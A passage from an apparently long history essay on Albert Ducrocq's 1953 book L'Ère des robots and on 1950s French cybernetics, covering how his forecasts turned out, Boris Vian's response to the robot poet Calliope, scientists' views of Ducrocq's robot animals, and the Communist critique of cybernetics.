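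Dubarle soon lost interest in the prospect. In a September 1950 article that Triclot quotes, he wrote that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was plenty of time to think about it. Triclot also connects the governing machine to French engineering of the period. Couffignal had modelled his calculator on the organisation of an office, with different parts working side by side, but the project failed in 1952. Ducrocq's ship likewise turns a chain of command into a circuit diagram, and organising machines like a staff naturally raised the question of who was in charge.

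### Confidence and its limits

Few of these worries appeared in the French books that explained cybernetics to the public. Johnson compared de Latil's book of 1953, Guilbaud's of 1954 and Ducrocq's of 1955, and found their picture of technology optimistic "almost without exception". The three writers trusted people to understand, master and adapt to their inventions. The books present guided missiles and pilotless rockets, alongside automatic pilots and workerless factories, as facts rather than moral questions. Wiener, by contrast, had worked on anti-aircraft systems during the war but refused military research after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

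Johnson found one moment of doubt, in de Latil, who remarked that the machines in which cybernetics could develop most fully seemed usable only for "works of death". Johnson's judgement of Ducrocq is based on the 1955 book. It probably holds for *L'Ère des robots* too, since the blogger who had a copy also found it very optimistic. But that is weak evidence for how Ducrocq treated unemployment or weapons in 1953.

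### How the forecasts turned out

Ducrocq was right that machines would take over much of the watching and correcting in factories. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted more than 4.6 million industrial robots in use worldwide in 2024. Most are arms that stay in one place and look little like the roaming robots that Ducrocq expected to be developed from his robot fox.

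Ducrocq's prediction that the number of computers would double every two years was too low at first and impossible in the long run. If the world had 500 computers in 1955, which is about the right order of magnitude, the rule gives 16,000 by 1965, and the United States alone had more than that by then. It gives about 17 trillion by 2025, or some 2,000 for every person alive. Ducrocq was extrapolating from the trend of his day, and Johnson mentions no date at which he expected the doubling to end.

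The depression Wiener predicted had not occurred by 1964 either. Unemployment in the United States was about 5 per cent that year, compared with roughly 25 per cent at the worst of the 1930s. Wiener nevertheless wrote in *God & Golem, Inc.*, published the same year, that unemployment caused by automation was "no longer conjectural" and had become a very vital difficulty of modern society.

Machines have only partly freed workers. Autopilots now fly airliners for most of a typical flight, but two pilots still sit in the cockpit, and much of their job is to watch the autopilot.

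## How French writers and scientists responded

No review of *L'Ère des robots* from 1953 to 1955 has turned up so far, though a newspaper archive may well contain one.

The closest thing to a response is a headline in the magazine *Le Haut-Parleur* of 15 June 1954, "L'ère des robots est une réalité" ("The age of robots is a reality"). The article was about Anatole, a radio-controlled figure that Jean Dussailly had made. According to *Anatole the Robot*, it stood 2.10 metres tall, weighed 140 kilograms and responded to ten commands. The headline may allude to Ducrocq's title, but the phrase was an obvious one by then. The article opened by regretting the public's hardly logical expectation that a robot should look human, although Anatole did look human. Anatole would probably have failed Ducrocq's 1955 test, because a person sent the orders and there is no sign that the machine corrected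 its own errors.

The other known reactions concern Ducrocq's machines or cybernetics as a whole.

### Boris Vian and the robot poet

The novelist Boris Vian published "Un robot-poète ne nous fait pas peur" ("A Robot Poet Doesn't Scare Us") in the weekly *Arts* on 10 April 1953. The auction house Aguttes, which catalogued the manuscript, describes it as a text about the robot that Albert Ducrocq built, but does not name the robot.

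The machine was almost certainly Calliope, which Ducrocq built in 1952 to compose texts. *The Ducrocq family of cybernetic animals were named "Miso"* mentions that Calliope made poems and pictures, and no other known machine of his wrote anything. Ducrocq said his cybernetic fox "spoke" a binary language, but it did so only by lighting a green bulb and a red one on its head.

Vian was therefore responding to Calliope, a machine that predates both his essay and Ducrocq's book, rather than reviewing the book. The library record for the book gives only the year 1953, so either text could have come out first, and Vian may not have been able to read the book before he wrote.

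It is unclear how Calliope composed its texts, and no sample of them has turned up. But a machine of that date could produce passable sentences by a simple method. In 1952 the British programmer Christopher Strachey programmed the computer at Manchester University to write love letters. He supplied a few sentence patterns with gaps, such as "You are my" followed by an adjective and a noun, and lists of words to fill them. The program used random numbers to pick a word for each gap. One result was "You are my avid fellow feeling".

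With 30 adjectives and 30 nouns, this single pattern gives 900 sentences. Five such sentences in a row have about 590 trillion possible combinations, so the program would almost never repeat itself, though it has no understanding of what "fellow feeling" means. Calliope may or may not have worked similarly.

Vian had trained as an engineer, and his novel *L'Écume des jours* (1947) features a piano that mixes a cocktail to match whatever tune someone plays on it. He was also translating American science fiction, and the lot that Aguttes catalogued includes his 1953 version of a story by Lewis Padgett. In *Boris Vian oulipien potentiel*, Reig (2022) finds that Vian was definitely interested in machine-made literature but had reservations, which Vian expressed in this essay.

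Vian's answer to the robot poet was that people should know more. He complained that the people in charge of the world wanted to turn everyone into specialised workers, and he told his readers to become specialists in everything instead. He wrote "L'avenir est à Pic de la Mirandole" ("The future belongs to Pico della Mirandola"), referring to the Renaissance scholar who at 23 offered to defend 900 theses on all kinds of subjects. He seems to have thought that machines mainly frighten people who don't know how they work.

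This is a good answer to a program like Strachey's. Once readers know about the word lists and random numbers, they can credit "avid fellow feeling" to chance and to the man who chose the words. Miso's "dislike" of turning also stops being mysterious once someone explains the disc.

But Vian doesn't seem to have taken his own advice. In *Afterthought to "A Robo-Poet Does Not Scare Us"*, a comment on an English translation of Vian's essay, Walach points out that the argument depends on a broad grasp of everything mechanical and cybernetic, yet Vian seems "dubiously ignorant" of the kind of machine that worries him. Walach doesn't entirely blame him, since a thorough description of Ducrocq's work may always have been hard to find.

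A bigger problem is that people can lose work to a machine even if they understand it. Someone who writes verses for greetings cards may know exactly how the word lists operate and still lose the job if the publisher is happy with the machine's verses. A poet who writes for pleasure loses nothing, but Vian was in both positions because he wrote poems and also took on a lot of other work to pay the bills.

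His advice to avoid specialising holds up better. Ducrocq himself guessed in 1955 that small garages would keep their workers, partly because the work was varied. If machines take the narrow, repetitive jobs first, a person who can do many things can find other work. But the advice would have been little comfort to a man of fifty who had spent his life adjusting rollers in a steel mill.

Reig notes that Vian preferred fixed forms to free verse and shared a taste for playing with letters and syllables with the later members of Oulipo, a group of writers who set themselves formal constraints. His friend Raymond Queneau co-founded Oulipo in 1960, the year after Vian died, and soon published *Cent mille milliards de poèmes* ("A Hundred Thousand Billion Poems"). The book consists of ten fourteen-line sonnets in which any line can be replaced by the corresponding line of another, giving 10^14 possible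 sonnets. Reading them all at one a minute would take about 190 million years.

Queneau is easy to identify as the poet behind this paper poetry machine because he wrote every line and made sure that they all fitted together. Reig leaves open whether Vian would have enjoyed Oulipo's more mathematical constraints. Planning literature did not excite Vian, and he was repelled by Raymond Roussel, a novelist who had built his books on elaborate wordplay.

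### What scientists made of the animals

Pierre de Latil presented Ducrocq's Miso as a variation on Grey Walter's tortoise. In *Thinking by Machine*, the English edition of his 1953 book, he wrote that Miso followed "much the same plan" but responded to the electric charge of nearby objects instead of light. He was slightly wrong about the sensor, which could also detect uncharged objects. His few lines on Miso are friendly, but they omit the decision organ, which was Ducrocq's main basis for claiming to have gone beyond Walter.

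Ducrocq thought his robot animals had theoretical value. He called them "machines à analogies" (analogy machines) and said they made possible the most interesting studies of how the nervous system works. The idea is reasonable, because someone with a theory about the brain can build a device that follows the theory and see whether it behaves as expected.

The fox's perception was interrupted, and Ducrocq thought the human brain also took in information only at intervals. He observed that people see separate pictures if only a few go by each second, but see "cinema" above a dozen or so, and that the ear similarly merges a rapid series of noises into one sound. He attributed both effects to the brain's intervals rather than to the eye or the ear.

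If one rhythm in the brain governed both sight and hearing, separate signals ought to merge at about the same rate in each, but they merge at different rates. A dozen pictures a second is roughly enough to give an impression of movement, but a bright lamp can visibly flicker at fifty flashes a second, and clicks begin to blend into a tone at around twenty. Only experiments on people could show this, because Ducrocq had built the interruptions into the fox himself.

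An artificial animal can prove that a few parts are enough to produce a certain kind of behaviour, as Walter's tortoise did with two valves. This is useful to anyone studying nerves because it removes a reason for assuming that the behaviour needs something complicated. It does not show whether real animals produce the behaviour in the same way.

Ducrocq also saw himself as an heir to the great makers of automata, above all Jacques de Vaucanson. He recalled that one wing of Vaucanson's mechanical duck had 400 parts. For Marmontel's play about Cleopatra, Vaucanson had made a snake that hissed as it darted across the stage and struck the queen's breast with great precision. Ducrocq wondered what such men would have built with modern electronics.

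In 1954 the mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud complained about fairground cybernetics and its electronic menageries, and he wanted the field to distance itself from them. He thought cybernetics was essentially about messages and control, which could be studied without building artificial animals.

Guilbaud's complaint fits Ducrocq's fox rather well, whether or not he had it in mind. Ducrocq had designed the fox partly for an audience. Visitors to a trade show could see it stop and look around, but the interesting part was the small change of current that stopped it, which they could not see.

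On the other hand, the robot animals attracted people to the subject. The schoolboy Paul-Alain Amouriq, for example, built his tortoise after reading about Walter's in a magazine. A chapter on the mathematics of messages probably wouldn't have had the same effect on many seventeen-year-olds.

Louis de Broglie, president of the Cercle d'études cybernétiques, was predictably more sympathetic to cybernetics. He chaired the study meetings that led to the volume *La cybernétique: théorie du signal et de l'information* (1951). He also wrote an essay on the philosophical meaning and practical scope of the subject, which he included in a 1956 collection of his writings. A Nobel laureate's interest no doubt helped the field's reputation. But his support for the field is little evidence of the merits of the fox, even though its maker was his former student.

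### The Communist objection

French Communist writers attacked cybernetics on political grounds. In the spring of 1953, at about the time of Vian's essay, the mathematician André Lentin published "La cybernétique: problèmes réels et mystification" ("Cybernetics: Real Problems and Mystification") in *La Pensée*, a review close to the French Communist Party. As his title indicates, he accepted that engineers had real problems of control and communication to solve, but he saw mystification in what others claimed on the basis of their solutions.

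The Soviet press was campaigning against cybernetics at the time, and a Soviet philosophical dictionary of 1954 called it a reactionary pseudoscience. According to the dictionary, cybernetics expressed the inhumanity of the bourgeois outlook because it sought to make the worker an extension of the machine. The dictionary also accused it of pursuing an imperialist utopia in which machines would replace living people, who think and fight for their interests, in both industry and war.

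Ducrocq would have rejected the first accusation, since he too wanted to stop using people as parts of a machine. He would have had to admit much of the second, because he hoped robots would replace people in industry and called this liberation.

The disagreement is about who owns the machines. When a gauge takes over the workers' job in a mill they own, they get a shorter day at the same income. If someone else owns the mill, they may lose their jobs, and they also lose their power to strike, which depends on the owner needing them. Ducrocq overlooks this when he pictures mankind commanding a people of robot slaves. The Communist critics saw the problem clearly, but they were objecting to private ownership more than to cybernetics, and a Soviet factory could use the same gauge.

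The Soviet authorities soon adopted a similar position, partly because the military needed computers. In 1955 the country's leading philosophy journal, which two years earlier had published an article on whom cybernetics served, published a defence of it by three scientists, Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov. French Communist writers then also softened their tone. Lentin later worked on the mathematics of formal languages, and in 1967 he published a textbook on formal grammars with the linguist Maurice Gross. Ducrocq had received his invitation to the Moscow computing institute by 1957, three years after the attack in the dictionary.
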